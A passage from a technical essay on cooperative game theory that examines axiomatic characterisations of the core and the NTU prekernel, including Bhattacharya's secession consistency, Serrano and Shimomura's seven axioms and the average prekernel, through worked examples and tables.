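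Another approach is to change the solution. Arribillaga (2009), in *El TM-Core en los juegos NTU*, removes from the core every payoff vector for which another core vector gives someone more and nobody less. In game E, this leaves only (1, 1, 1). He proves that the remaining set is non-empty whenever the core is non-empty, and that it is consistent even if V(N) is level, as long as the sets of all smaller coalitions are non-leveled. He also shows that any individually rational and consistent solution lies inside this set. The core therefore cannot satisfy all of Peleg's axioms on any class that contains a game like E.

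Removing these vectors doesn't help with game F, where V(12) is level. No vector in V(123) gives any player more than (1, ½, ½) does without giving another player less, so this division remains, and it still fails the test in the reduced game.

### The core without non-levelness

Bhattacharya names one earlier exception to the general practice, Hans Keiding's 1986 characterisation of the core. It uses neither non-levelness nor a consistency axiom, so examples like E and F do not affect it. One of its axioms is antimonotonicity: if V(N) stays the same and smaller coalitions lose some of their options, every payoff vector in the solution stays in the solution. The idea is that weakening these coalitions should not make an acceptable division unacceptable.

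*Axiomatic Foundations of a Unifying Core* also characterises the core without consistency. It covers games in effectiveness form, which describe the outcomes that each coalition can bring about. In this setting, the core includes stable matchings, among other solutions.

Bhattacharya keeps consistency but changes the reduced game. In his secession reduced game on a subgroup T, the outsiders have left and nobody can hire them. Every smaller coalition S in T has its original set V(S). For T as a whole, there are two cases:

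- If V(T) contains T's part of x, T keeps V(T) and may renegotiate.
- If it does not, T keeps its part of x and can only throw payoff away.

The table compares the two reduced games for players 2 and 3 in the examples above.

| Game and payoff | Reduced game | Player 2 alone | Player 3 alone | Both together | Is the pair's payoff in the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, (1, 0, 0) | Davis–Maschler | 0 | 0 | up to 1 each | No |
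| E, (1, 0, 0) | Secession | 0 | 0 | up to 0 each | Yes |
| F, (1, ½, ½) | Davis–Maschler | 1 | 0 | 1 to divide | No |
| F, (1, ½, ½) | Secession | 0 | 0 | up to ½ each | Yes |

Bhattacharya's first theorem covers all NTU games as defined above, with or without non-levelness. The core is the only solution that satisfies four axioms:

- Weak efficiency: the grand coalition cannot improve on any payoff vector in the solution.
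- Non-emptiness for one-player games.
- Secession consistency: if x is in the solution, each subgroup's part of x is in the solution of its secession reduced game.
- Converse secession consistency: in a game with at least two players, if the grand coalition cannot improve on x and every smaller subgroup's part of x is in the solution of its secession reduced game, then x is in the solution.

We first check that the core satisfies the two consistency axioms. Let x be in the core. In the secession reduced game on T, smaller coalitions have their original options, so they cannot improve on x. T itself either has its original options too or can get nothing better than its part of x. So T's part of x is in the core of the reduced game. Conversely, suppose that x satisfies the conditions of the last axiom but some smaller coalition T can improve on it. Then V(T) contains T's part of x, so T keeps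 V(T) in its own reduced game and can improve on x there too, a contradiction.

Now let σ be any solution that satisfies the four axioms.

1. σ lies inside the core. Suppose that x is in σ but not in the core. By weak efficiency, the grand coalition cannot improve on x, so some smaller coalition T can. T then keeps V(T) in its secession reduced game. By secession consistency, T's part of x is in the solution of that game, although T can improve on it. This violates weak efficiency.
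2. σ contains the core. In a one-player game, weak efficiency and non-emptiness leave only the highest payoff the player can get, which is the core. Suppose that the claim holds for all games with fewer than n players, and let x be in the core of a game with n players. Every smaller subgroup's part of x is in the core of its reduced game, and hence in σ. By converse secession consistency, x is in σ.

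This proof does not depend on the shape of the boundary. The secession reduced games of a hedonic game are themselves hedonic, so the theorem also holds for hedonic games alone. Bhattacharya shows that none of the four axioms is redundant. Without secession consistency, for example, the solution could contain every weakly efficient payoff vector.

The proof is short partly because the axioms are close to the definition of the core. Weak efficiency in T's reduced game means that T cannot improve on x, which is what the core requires. Peleg's axioms assume less about larger coalitions. He requires only that no single player gets less than he could alone, and the power of larger coalitions follows from their ability to hire outsiders. Avoiding non-levelness thus means using a reduced game without hiring, although the kernel's surpluses depend on hiring.

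The second case in the definition also needs a defence, because a subgroup that cannot secure its part of x still receives it after the outsiders leave, but can't redistribute it. In game F, players 2 and 3 keep ½ each, although they earn nothing together and shared money freely while player 1 was there.

Bhattacharya's second theorem replaces the converse axiom and non-emptiness for one-player games with Keiding's antimonotonicity, a weak form of non-emptiness and a weak form of continuity. The non-emptiness axiom applies when the solution is empty for every smaller coalition with at least two members. If some payoff vector then gives each player at least what he could get alone, the solution of the whole game must not be empty. The continuity axiom applies to games that differ only in V(N). If the sets V(N) approach a limit and payoff vectors from the solutions approach x, then x is in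 the solution of the limit game.

The dating game shows why continuity takes the place of non-levelness. To prove that the solution contains the core vector (1, 2), we could raise what the two people get alone to 1 and 2, respectively. If the game were non-leveled, (1, 2) would then be the only core payoff, so the solution would have to contain it. By antimonotonicity, the solution would still contain it after we lowered the individual payoffs again. But in the dating game, (1.5, 2) and (2, 2) also remain in the core, so the solution could contain one of those instead of (1, 2).

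Bhattacharya therefore also lets the couple reach (1 + δ, 2 + δ) for a small δ, and raises the individual payoffs to these amounts. Only this vector now gives both people at least their individual payoffs, so the solution must contain it. By antimonotonicity, it stays in the solution when the individual payoffs return to 0. As δ shrinks to 0, it follows by continuity that (1, 2) is in the solution of the original game. He shows that the other four axioms are enough for non-leveled two-player games.

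Someone who thinks that (2, 2) should rule out (1, 2) has a reason to reject continuity here. No payoff is wasted at (1 + δ, 2 + δ) in its own game, but some is wasted at the limit, (1, 2). Arribillaga's smaller core contains (1 + δ, 2 + δ) but not (1, 2), so it violates continuity.

A third theorem weakens secession consistency by never letting the subgroup as a whole renegotiate. It adds an axiom that excludes a payoff vector x if some coalition of all players but one has a solution payoff that gives every member more than x gives any of them. The core is then the smallest solution that satisfies the axioms, but not the only one. The rule that lets a coalition object only by paying all its members the same also satisfies them. In game A, this rule allows (5, 1, 0), although players 2 and 3 together get only 1 and could earn 2 by themselves.

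## How is the kernel defined and characterised when utility cannot be transferred?

The kernel compares one player's surplus with another's, so to find it we need to know how much the members of a coalition can gain by leaving. To find the core of an NTU game, we only need to know whether they can all gain. In a TU game the excess v(S) − x(S) gives the amount, but an NTU game has no number v(S) to subtract the payoffs from.

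The first attempts looked for a number to replace the usual excess. In 1975 Ehud Kalai introduced excess functions, which assign each coalition and payoff vector a number measuring what the members could gain. In 1994 Louis Billera and Richard McLean worked with support functions, which give the highest weighted total payoff a coalition can reach for each choice of weights on its members.

Moldovanu (1990), in *Stable Bargained Equilibria for Assignment Games Without Side Payments*, gives an example in which the division under Kalai's kernel depends on the units of utility. Two players each earn 0 alone, and together they can reach any point on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 2). Kalai's kernel gives both players the same gain, which leads to (⅔, ⅔). If we measure player 2's payoff in units twice as large, the line runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The same rule then gives (½, ½), which is (½, 1) in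 the old units, although the players' options have not changed.

Serrano and Shimomura criticise both constructions for violating independence of units, which they treat as a minimal requirement, and they see no clear economic meaning in either.

### Balance at the local exchange rate

Serrano restates the prekernel using outside options instead of excesses. Each player in a pair gets his outside option plus half of what remains of their joint payoff after both outside options are subtracted. Player i's outside option against j, written d_i, is the most he can get from a coalition that excludes j and gives its other members their payoffs in x. This definition still works without transfers, so only "half of what remains" needs a new meaning.

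Suppose a differentiable function g describes the boundary of V(N), so that g(x) = 0 on the boundary and g(x) < 0 inside. Let g_i(x) be its partial derivative with respect to player i's payoff. If i gives up a small amount t and the payoffs of all players other than i and j stay fixed, j can gain about t × g_i(x)/g_j(x). This ratio is the exchange rate between the two players at x.

The game is smooth if such a function exists and all its partial derivatives are positive on the boundary. In a smooth game, the NTU prekernel is the set of efficient payoff vectors at which every pair of players i and j satisfies

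g_i(x)(x_i − d_i) = g_j(x)(x_j − d_j).

The derivatives convert the two players' gains over their outside options into a common unit that is valid only near x. In a TU game, g(x) = x(N) − v(N), so every derivative is 1 and the condition becomes x_i − d_i = x_j − d_j, the prekernel equation. In Moldovanu's example the boundary is 2x1 + x2 = 2, so the condition is 2x1 = x2, which gives (½, 1) whichever units we use.

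The definition also settles the earlier complaint about recording player 1's payoff in game A in half-units. The three players can then reach any payoffs with ½x1 + x2 + x3 = 6, so the game is no longer a TU game. At (6, 2, 1), player 1's outside option against player 2 is 4 and player 2's is 1. The two sides of the condition, ½(6 − 4) and 2 − 1, both equal 1. So (6, 2, 1), which is (3, 2, 1) in the original units, is in the NTU prekernel.

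The condition has a second source in Nash's theory of bargaining. Take the product of the two gains, (x_i − d_i)(x_j − d_j), and move along the boundary by taking t from i. The product changes by about

t (g_i/g_j)(x_i − d_i) − t (x_j − d_j),

which is zero exactly when the condition holds. The NTU prekernel therefore consists of the payoffs at which every pair's Nash product is momentarily flat. Suppose that the smaller coalitions are powerless and V(N) is convex. Then only one payoff vector qualifies, and it is Nash's solution, which John Harsanyi had extended from two players to any number in 1959 by requiring balance for every pair.

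If both outside options are 0, the condition means that 1 per cent of one player's payoff trades for 1 per cent of the other's. Geometrically, the condition means that x is the midpoint of a segment of the tangent to the pair's boundary at x. The segment runs from the point where i gets only d_i to the point where j gets only d_j. The bisection property of the TU kernel used the ends of the core instead, but the tangent version does not require x to be in the core.

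Serrano derived this solution by applying his bargaining model to NTU games and letting the risk of a breakdown go to zero, rather than by looking for a formula that resembled the kernel, so the definition is less arbitrary than it might look. Michael Maschler, Guillermo Owen and Bezalel Peleg had already studied the same condition in 1988 for pure bargaining problems, in which only the whole group can achieve anything, and named the solution the Nash set. Serrano and Shimomura use that name, while Iñarra and colleagues call it the kernel.

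### Splitting two dollars

When the feasible set is not convex, several payoffs can satisfy the condition even for two players. In an example from Serrano and Shimomura, two people can split two dollars if they agree on how, and get nothing otherwise. Each values a share of a dollars at a if it is at most one dollar and at 4a − 3 if it is larger, so money beyond the first dollar counts four times as much.

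If player 1 takes the smaller share, the payoffs satisfy 4x1 + x2 = 5. The outside options are 0, so the condition is 4x1 = x2, which gives utilities of (5/8, 5/2). In money, player 1 gets 62.5 cents and player 2 gets $1.375. By symmetry, (5/2, 5/8) is also a solution. The third solution is the equal split, (1, 1). The boundary has a corner there, but Iñarra and colleagues point out that a smooth version of the example is easy to write. Rounding the corner off symmetrically makes the exchange rate at (1, 1) one to one, so the condition holds.

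Serrano and Shimomura accept the equal split (1, 1) even though the product of the payoffs is only 1 there, less than at any nearby efficient division, and 25/16 at the two unequal divisions. They explain that they never set out to maximise anything. Their axioms lead to a condition on trade-offs at the solution, which minima satisfy as well as maxima. Mamoru Kaneko's 1980 extension of Nash's solution keeps only the divisions with the highest product, so it discards the one division that treats two identical people identically and violates Nash's axiom of symmetry.

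The players could do better than (1, 1) by tossing a coin for both dollars. The winner's payoff would be 5, so each player's expected payoff would be 2.5. This is why most bargaining theory assumes a convex set. Serrano and Shimomura drop the assumption because a lottery may be inappropriate in some disputes and because some people do not value lotteries by their expected payoff.

The drawback is that the theory leaves three answers to a very simple problem. However, if a sequence of games and the slopes of their boundaries converge, any limit of payoffs in the games' NTU prekernels is in the NTU prekernel of the limit game. A single-valued extension by John Conley and Simon Wilkie lacks this property, because its answer can jump when a sequence of non-convex problems approaches a convex one.

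### Seven axioms

Serrano and Shimomura's theorem of 1998 combines Nash's axioms for two players with Peleg's two consistency axioms. It holds for any class of smooth games that contains all the smooth two-player games. On such a class, the NTU prekernel is the only solution that satisfies seven axioms, of which the first five apply to two-player games only:

- Non-emptiness.
- Efficiency.
- Equal treatment in TU games.
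- Scale invariance: if we change the unit or the zero point of any player's payoff, the solution payoffs change in the same way.
- Local independence, which we come to below.
- Bilateral consistency, which is consistency for pairs of players.
- Converse consistency.

Scale invariance is stronger than the covariance in Peleg's theorem, because each player's utility may be multiplied by a different factor. Equal treatment is weaker than Nash's symmetry axiom, because it applies only to symmetric problems with transferable utility.

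The definition of a game in this work includes non-levelness for every coalition. An earlier version, *An Axiomatization of the Prekernel of Nontransferable Utility Games* (Serrano and Shimomura, 1996), uses the same name for the condition. Smoothness is a slightly stronger condition on the grand coalition. A non-leveled boundary can still be level at a single point, as the curve x2 = −x1³ is at 0, but smoothness requires positive derivatives, which rule this out and give every pair of players a usable exchange rate everywhere.

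Local independence concerns two games in which each player can earn the same alone in one as in the other. If x is in the solution of the first game, lies on the boundary in both, and has the same exchange rate in both, then x must also be in the solution of the second, even if the boundaries differ elsewhere.

Nash instead used independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the solution to stay the same when other options are removed. Local independence implies this for smooth problems, because if the set of options shrinks but its smooth boundary still passes through x, the boundary must keep its slope there. Unlike Nash's axiom, local independence also covers changes that add options.

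The difference matters when the feasible set may not be convex. Nash's proof encloses the set in a triangle, finds the triangle's solution by symmetry, and then removes the added options. In the two-dollar example, the triangle for (5/8, 5/2) lies under the line 4x1 + x2 = 5. But the players can reach (5/2, 5/8), which is above this line. We cannot obtain the original problem by removing options from the triangle, so Nash's axiom does not determine a solution.

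Serrano and Shimomura argue that the stronger axiom is no harder to defend, because Nash explained his own axiom by a principle of "no action at a distance", which fits local independence better. Ken-ichi Inada proposed local independence in 1964, and Ryo-ichi Nagahisa used it in 1991 to characterise competitive markets, where prices depend only on how people trade goods off at the margin.

In 1975 Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule under which distant options matter. It gives two players gains in proportion to the most that each could get. In Moldovanu's example their rule also leads to (½, 1). If player 2 can no longer get more than about 1.5, while the boundary near (½, 1) stays as it was, the rule gives about (0.57, 0.86) because player 2's maximum gain is smaller. Local independence requires the solution to stay at (½, 1).

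The consistency axioms are not enough to distinguish between the two rules. Since the theorem requires non-emptiness only for two players, we can extend Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule to larger games by accepting every efficient vector that agrees with it for each pair of players, and this extension satisfies the other six axioms. For convex pure bargaining problems, however, Terje Lensberg proved in 1988 that consistency makes Nash's independence axiom unnecessary. On Serrano and Shimomura's larger class of games, both consistency and local independence are needed.

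### The proof

The two-player proof turns any smooth game into a TU game that resembles it at one point. Let σ be a solution that satisfies the axioms, and let x be in the NTU prekernel of a two-player game.

1. Draw the tangent to the boundary at x, and replace the pair's feasible set by everything on or below the tangent. The exchange rate at x is unchanged, so x still satisfies the condition. On a straight line only one point does, the midpoint between the two outside options, so x is that midpoint.
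2. Subtract from each player's payoff what he can earn alone, and multiply the result by g_i(x). The new game is a TU game in which both players earn 0 alone. By non-emptiness, efficiency and equal treatment, σ contains the equal split and nothing else.
3. Return to the old units. By scale invariance, the solution of the game with the straight boundary is x alone.
4. Put the original boundary back. It has the same slope at x, so by local independence σ contains x in the original game.

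In the two-dollar example, the tangent at (5/8, 5/2) is 4x1 + x2 = 5. If we measure player 1's payoff in units a quarter as large, the two players can divide 5 freely along this line. Each gets 2.5, which is 5/8 for player 1 in the original units.

The same steps exclude every other point. For example, if σ contained (½, 3), which is also on the line 4x1 + x2 = 5, then by local independence σ would also contain it in the game with the straight boundary. But the only solution of that game is (5/8, 5/2).

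The argument for three or more players is due to Peleg. If the NTU prekernel of a game is empty, every efficient vector fails the test for some pair of players, so σ is also empty.

This part of the proof requires a smooth boundary. When the boundary has corners, the NTU prekernel remains consistent, but Serrano and Shimomura note that it loses converse consistency. A corner allows a range of exchange rates, so there may be a rate for each pair of players that balances their payoffs even though no single set of rates balances all the pairs at once.

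Their second theorem covers smooth games with a non-empty core. On this class, the same seven axioms characterise the intersection of the core and the NTU prekernel. Consistency now also requires every pair's reduced game to have a non-empty core. At a payoff in the NTU prekernel but outside the core, some player's outside option exceeds his payoff. By the balance condition, the same is then true of the other player in some pair containing him, so that pair's reduced game has an empty core, as in game B.

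Moldovanu earlier characterised this intersection for assignment games, using Nash's independence axiom. Serrano and Shimomura observe that his proof tacitly assumes that the solution of a two-player game is a single payoff. Without either that assumption or local independence, one can show only that a solution contains the intersection.

### A game with no balanced division

Every TU game has a non-empty prekernel, but the NTU prekernel of an ordinary game can be empty. Moldovanu takes an example from Maschler and Owen, which is changed slightly here to make it non-leveled. In this game, G, each of the three players earns 0 alone, and all three together can divide 120 freely. Players 1 and 2 can reach any payoffs with 2x1 + 3x2 ≤ 180, so player 1 could get up to 90 or player 2 up to 60. The other two pairs have 0 to divide.

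The exchange rate in the grand coalition is one to one, so balance requires equal gains over outside options.

1. Player 3 is no more useful to player 1 than to player 2, so their outside options against each other are equal. Hence both get the same payoff t.
2. Against player 3, player 1 can hire player 2 for t and keep 90 − 1.5t. Player 2 can hire player 1 for t and keep 60 − ⅔t. If these amounts are negative, the outside option is 0.
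3. Player 3's position against each of them is the same. So both can be in balance with him only if their own outside options are equal.
4. That happens at t = 36, where both options are 36. Player 3 then gets 0, and the total is 72 instead of 120. It also happens when both options are 0, which requires t ≥ 90. Player 3 then gets t as well, and the total is at least 270.

No efficient payoff vector balances all three pairs. The table shows what goes wrong at (45, 50, 25), which is in the core.

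| Pair | First player's surplus | Second player's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −45 | −50 |
| 2 and 3 | −20 | −25 |
| 3 and 1 | −25 | −30 |

Player 1 has the stronger position against player 2, player 2 against player 3, and player 3 against player 1. Such a cycle cannot occur in a TU game, where outweighing is transitive. The proof of transitivity relies on each coalition having the same excess for every player who uses it. In game G, players 1 and 2 both use the coalition 12 against player 3, but its excess is −30 for player 1 and −20 for player 2.

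Since the theorem shows that no other solution satisfies the seven axioms, this example means that no solution can satisfy them and also assign a payoff to every smooth game. Serrano and Shimomura regard existence and characterisation as separate questions, which is logically correct. But the axioms don't help the players in game G choose a division.

The NTU prekernel does exist in some important classes. Besides TU games, these include pure bargaining problems, convex or not, and symmetric games. Moldovanu added assignment games, here between men and women, in which each couple's feasible set is convex and non-leveled. His proof lets the couples bargain repeatedly:

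1. Begin at a core payoff vector that is as good as possible for one side, say the men.
2. Each couple in turn divides what it can reach by Nash's rule, with the partners' outside options as the point of disagreement.
3. As men's payoffs fall and women's rise, a woman can attract another man more cheaply, and a man has to offer another woman more. The men's bargaining positions therefore keep getting worse, so their payoffs never recover.
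4. The payoffs on each side move in one direction only and stay in the core, so they converge. At the limit no couple wants to bargain again.

A man and a woman who are not a couple are automatically in balance at such a payoff vector, because each one's outside option against the other equals his or her current payoff. Moldovanu's argument works for many bargaining rules besides Nash's, so existence in these games depends more on the market's structure than on the particular condition. In 2019, Iñarra and colleagues still described existence as a problem for NTU games in general.

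### Balance on average

Orshan and Zarzuelo (2000), in *The bilateral consistent prekernel for NTU games*, ask for less than balance in every pair. A player may have the stronger position against some opponents if he has an equally weaker position against the others. With s_ij(x) = d_i − x_i for the surplus of i against j, their solution consists of the efficient payoff vectors at which, for every player i,

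Σ [g_i(x) s_ij(x) − g_j(x) s_ji(x)] = 0,

where the sum runs over all players j other than i. Serrano and Shimomura call this set the average prekernel, since it is not bilaterally consistent despite its original name. It contains the NTU prekernel, where every term of the sum is zero.

In game G, (45, 50, 25) is in the average prekernel. Player 1 is ahead of player 2 by 5, player 2 is ahead of player 3 by 5, and player 3 is ahead of player 1 by 5.

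The two solutions coincide in every TU game. Outweighing is transitive there, so some player is outweighed by nobody. All the terms in his sum are at least 0 and add up to 0, so each is 0. We can set him aside and repeat the argument for the remaining players until every pair is in balance. The solutions also coincide in pure bargaining problems. The outside options are constants there, so each player i has a single number g_i(x)(x_i − d_i), and the condition requires this number to equal the average of the other players' numbers. This is possible only if all the numbers are equal.

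So the new solution differs from the old one only where the coalitions have power and payoff does not transfer freely, which is where the old one can fail to exist. Serrano and Shimomura report that Orshan and Zarzuelo proved the average prekernel non-empty for a large class of NTU games. *The Bilateral Consistent Prekernel, the Core, and NTU Bankruptcy Problems* (2003), by Orshan, Zarzuelo and Federico Valenciano, introduces boundary separating games and shows that in these games the average prekernel also intersects the core. Boundary separating games include bankruptcy games in which the creditors' payoffs are not transferable.

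Serrano and Shimomura's 2006 journal paper provides a bargaining model for the average prekernel. The rules differ from Serrano's only at the start. A randomly chosen player may accept or reject the status quo. If he rejects it, he must bargain with an opponent who is then chosen at random. As the probability ρ that the status quo survives a failed negotiation approaches 1, the equilibrium payoffs approach the average prekernel.

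The result requires V(N) to be convex. It also requires that if a coalition can secure certain payoffs for its members, every larger coalition containing it can secure the same payoffs for them. Under these conditions, a fixed-point argument shows that an equilibrium exists for every ρ below 1.

At the status quo (45, 50, 25) in game G with ρ = 0.9, player 1 expects to gain 0.25 if he has to bargain with player 2 and to lose 0.25 if he has to bargain with player 3. He therefore has no reason to reject the status quo. If he knew that he would meet player 2, he would reject it, so it would not last in Serrano's original model. The new equilibrium depends on the players having to commit before they know whom they will face. That is plausible for someone who reopens a whole contract, but less so for someone who can choose which colleague to visit.

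### Consistency on average

The axioms change in a similar way. Average consistency requires each player's payoff to be the average of what he gets in the solutions of his two-player reduced games with each of the other players. The table shows this for (45, 50, 25) in game G.

| Pair | Amount shared | Outside options | Balanced division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 95 | 0 and 0 | 47.5 and 47.5 |
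| 1 and 3 | 70 | 15 and 0 | 42.5 and 27.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 75 | 30 and 0 | 52.5 and 22.5 |

Player 1's average is (47.5 + 42.5)/2 = 45, and the other two players' averages are 50 and 25. The converse axiom requires a solution to include every efficient vector that passes this test. Average consistency is weaker than consistency, but its converse is stronger than converse consistency, because more vectors pass the test and the solution must include them all.

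Game G is convenient because the boundary of V(N) is flat. The test breaks down when the boundary curves. Suppose that V(N) is strictly convex and that each pair has just one balanced division. Moving one pair at a time to its balanced division, while everyone else's payoff stays at x, gives one boundary vector for each pair. If x passes the test, it is the average of these vectors. The average of different points on a strictly convex boundary lies inside the set, but x is on the boundary, so all the vectors must equal x and every pair is already in balance. With Davis–Maschler reduced games, average consistency therefore leads back to the ordinary NTU prekernel and its existence problem.

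Serrano and Shimomura draw a stronger conclusion from a similar argument. Their theorem states that, for Davis–Maschler reduced games, no solution satisfies average consistency, its converse and the five axioms for two players. This seems too strong. One possible rule agrees with the NTU prekernel for two players and, in larger games, accepts exactly the efficient vectors that pass the average test. It satisfies both average axioms by construction, and the other five apply only to two players. However, this rule is empty in any game of the kind just described that has no balanced payoff vector, so it is not a remedy.

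Their solution is to straighten the boundary. In the reduced hyperplane game of a pair, the outside options are the same as before, but the pair may choose any payoffs on or below the tangent at x. In this game, player i's balanced payoff is

x_i + ½ [s_ij(x) − (g_j(x)/g_i(x)) s_ji(x)].

The average of these amounts over all opponents equals x_i exactly when i's sum in the definition of the average prekernel is zero. With this reduced game, average consistency, its converse and the same five axioms for two players characterise the average prekernel on smooth games and, on smooth games with a non-empty core, its intersection with the core. Orshan and Zarzuelo instead first characterised the solution for games in which every coalition has a flat boundary, and then used local independence to extend it to smooth games.

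Using the tangent means assuming transfers that the players cannot make, and Serrano and Shimomura call this assumption fictitious. The proof of their 1998 theorem also uses a tangent, but only to compare two games through local independence. Here the tangent is part of the consistency axiom itself, so the objection to importing transfers into an NTU game is stronger.

Average consistency also lacks the interpretation that made consistency attractive. If players 1 and 2 in game G accept what player 3 gets and appeal together, the court gives them 47.5 each instead of confirming their awards of 45 and 50. Player 1 would want to appeal with player 2 but not with player 3. The original awards stand only if no player can choose whom to appeal with.

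## Can the kernel be characterised without non-levelness?

The non-levelness assumption can be dropped only in part. Serrano and Shimomura assume that every coalition's feasible set is non-leveled, but their proof uses the assumption only for the grand coalition. If the boundary of V(N) has a flat part, the proof fails, and we found no paper from 2022 to 2026 that repairs it. The closest recent papers address other questions. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) defines a kernel for games whose worths depend on an unknown state of the world, and shows that it contains the nucleolus and lies in the bargaining set, as in ordinary TU games. *TU-games with utilities* (2024) studies the prenucleolus of TU games.

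The calculations below are our own, except where we credit them to someone else.

### Smaller coalitions can have level sets

The proof compares players two at a time. In a pair's reduced game, the pair's feasible set is a slice of V(N). Smaller coalitions affect this game only through two numbers, the players' outside options, so the slopes of those coalitions' boundaries don't matter. The seven axioms therefore still characterise the NTU prekernel when smaller coalitions' feasible sets violate non-levelness, provided that V(N) is smooth and every outside option is finite.

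In game F, the three players divide 2 units, and players 1 and 2 can leave together with up to 1 each. Players 1 and 2 have equal outside options against each other, so both get the same payoff t, and player 3 gets 2 − 2t. If t is at most 1, player 1 can get 1 by leaving with player 2, while player 3 can get only 0 without player 1. Balance between players 1 and 3 then requires t − 1 = 2 − 2t, so t = 1. If t were above 1, the pair could not give player 2 his payoff t, so player 1's outside option would be 0. Balance would then require t = 2 − 2t, so t = ⅔, a contradiction. So (1, 1, 0) is the only balanced division.

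The sudden drop in player 1's outside option can leave a game without a prekernel payoff. Suppose that all three players can divide 2.4 instead of 2. The first case requires t ≤ 1 but now gives t ≈ 1.13, and the second requires t > 1 but gives t = 0.8, so no division balances every pair. If players 1 and 2 could share their 2 units freely, the game would be a TU game and would have a prekernel payoff. Non-levelness prevents this kind of jump but, as game G showed, does not guarantee that a prekernel payoff exists.

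### A flat part in the grand coalition's boundary

Now suppose two players earn 0 alone and can earn up to 1 each by cooperating. Their feasible set is a box with its corner at (1, 1). The table applies the balance condition, g1(x1 − d1) = g2(x2 − d2), to three points on the boundary.

| Payoffs | g1 and g2 | Balance condition |
|---|---|---|
| (½, 1), on the top side | 0 and 1 | 0 = 1 |
| (1, ½), on the right side | 1 and 0 | 1 = 0 |
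| (1, 1), at the corner | undefined | undefined |

On the top side the exchange rate is zero, and at the corner there is no single rate.

The two-player proof also fails here, because it multiplies each player's gain by g_i and later reverses this. If g_1 is 0, the multiplication turns every payoff of player 1 into 0 and cannot be reversed. We cannot avoid such pairs by looking only at larger games, because consistency requires the reduced game of every pair to belong to the class. If V(N) is level, some of these reduced games can be boxes.

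Deleting non-levelness from the definition of a game would not admit the box, because Serrano and Shimomura also require that the boundary points at which nobody gets more than in a given vector form a bounded set. The box violates this requirement because player 1 can lose any amount while player 2 stays at 1. The requirement ensures that a pair can settle any conflict between its outside options. If player 1's option is 2 and player 2's is 0, a pair that shares 2 units of money can choose (2, 0). In the box, player 1 gets at most 1, so he always falls short of his option, and no positive exchange rate can balance his loss against a gain for player 2.

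One could still accept the corner whenever some exchange rate balances the players there, as a rate of one to one does when the outside options are 0. But the axiom of local independence compares slopes, so it would then need a new form. Serrano and Shimomura remark that for non-smooth problems one could require only that the two boundaries share a supporting line, meaning a line that touches the feasible set at x with the whole set on one side.

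This version is too strong for boxes. The lines x1 + x2 = 2 and 2x1 + x2 = 3 both support the box at (1, 1). If a solution accepts (1, 1) in the box, it must also accept it when the pair can reach everything on or under the second line. But scale invariance and equal treatment allow only (¾, 1½) there, so the solution must reject (1, 1) in the box.

The solution must exclude the sides too. The line x2 = 1 supports the box at (½, 1) and also supports a smaller box with its corner there. If the solution of the first box contains (½, 1), so must the solution of the second, but the argument about corners rules that out. The solution of the first box is therefore empty, which violates non-emptiness.

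A weaker version would carry x over only to games that have all the original supporting lines at x. This avoids the contradiction but no longer determines the solution, because a rule that accepts every corner, regardless of the outside options, also satisfies the weaker version.

### Testing Bhattacharya's axioms

Bhattacharya ends his paper on the core by suggesting that some of his axioms might help to study other solutions, such as the kernel, on wider classes of games. TU games are a reasonable class on which to test this, because an axiom that the kernel violates there cannot be part of a characterisation of it on a larger class.

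The prekernel may not be defined for his secession reduced game, even when the original game is a TU game. At (3, 2, 1) in the TU game A, players 1 and 2 get 5 together but could earn only 4 by themselves. Under his definition they keep their payoffs and can only throw some away, so their feasible set is the box with its corner at (3, 2). This reduced game is level, so the prekernel is not defined for it.

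Accepting the corner of every box does not help. At (3.5, 1.5, 1), every pair also gets more than it could earn by itself, so every pair's reduced game is again a box. The box with its corner at (3.5, 1.5) differs from the one at (3, 2) only in the players' units, and the same holds for the other two pairs. A scale-invariant rule must therefore accept both payoff vectors or neither, although only one is in the kernel. The reduced game omits the outside options that distinguish them.

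Suppose instead that players 1 and 2 may divide their 5 units freely. Each can secure 0 alone, so the prekernel gives them (2.5, 2.5) instead of (3, 2). Player 1's advantage over player 2 came from what each could earn with player 3, whom neither can hire in a secession game. (2, 2, 2) is the only division of game A that agrees with the prekernel of the secession game for every pair.

The next table tests the kernel on TU games against the axioms in Bhattacharya's first two theorems.

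| Axiom | Does the kernel satisfy it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weak efficiency | Yes | The players divide all of v(N) |
| Non-emptiness for one-player games | Yes | The player gets his worth |
| Secession consistency | No | In game B, players 1 and 2 get 4 and 14 but could divide 20 by themselves |
| Converse secession consistency | No | It requires too many divisions for two players |
| Antimonotonicity | No | Weakening players 1 and 2 in game A changes the division |
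| Weak non-emptiness | Yes | The kernel is non-empty whenever an imputation exists |
| Weak continuity | Yes | Limits preserve the kernel's conditions |

Secession consistency fails because, together with weak efficiency, it keeps a solution inside the core, so no solution that satisfies both can assign a payoff to game B.

The kernel violates the converse axiom even for two players. Suppose that they earn 0 alone and 4 together, and consider the payoffs (3, 1). The only smaller subgroups are the single players, and each one's reduced game gives him his current payoff. Both therefore pass, so the axiom requires the solution to contain (3, 1), but the kernel contains only (2, 2).

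Antimonotonicity requires that weakening smaller coalitions never removes a payoff vector from the solution, and the kernel violates it in game A. If we lower v(12) from 4 to 0, the surplus of player 1 against player 3 at (3, 2, 1) falls from −1 to −3, while player 3's surplus against player 1 stays at −1. The kernel therefore loses (3, 2, 1) and becomes (2, 1.5, 2.5).

No solution that uses the players' threats to select a single division could satisfy antimonotonicity. Take any two games with the same v(N), and form a third in which every smaller coalition has the lower of its two worths. If the solution always contains exactly one payoff vector, antimonotonicity requires the third game to have the same vector as each of the first two, so the solution depends only on v(N). The prekernel of a three-player game contains exactly one vector, so the conflict already arises with three players.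 The axiom suits the core because a weaker coalition has fewer objections. In the kernel, weakening a coalition also changes the players' threats against one another.

### Approaching a level game through non-level ones

We could also define the solution of a level game as a limit of solutions of non-level games, or impose a continuity axiom that has the same effect. Dietzenbacher and Yanovskaya (2022), in *The equal split-off set for NTU-games*, note that non-level games can approximate every game in their model, which allows only nonnegative payoffs.

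Their own solution shows how much the condition can matter. In the equal split-off procedure, a coalition that can give its members the highest equal payoff takes it and leaves. The remaining players then repeat the step with the departed players' help. In one of their examples, which we call game H, player 1 gets 0 alone, player 2 gets 1 alone, and together they can reach any payoffs up to (2, 1).

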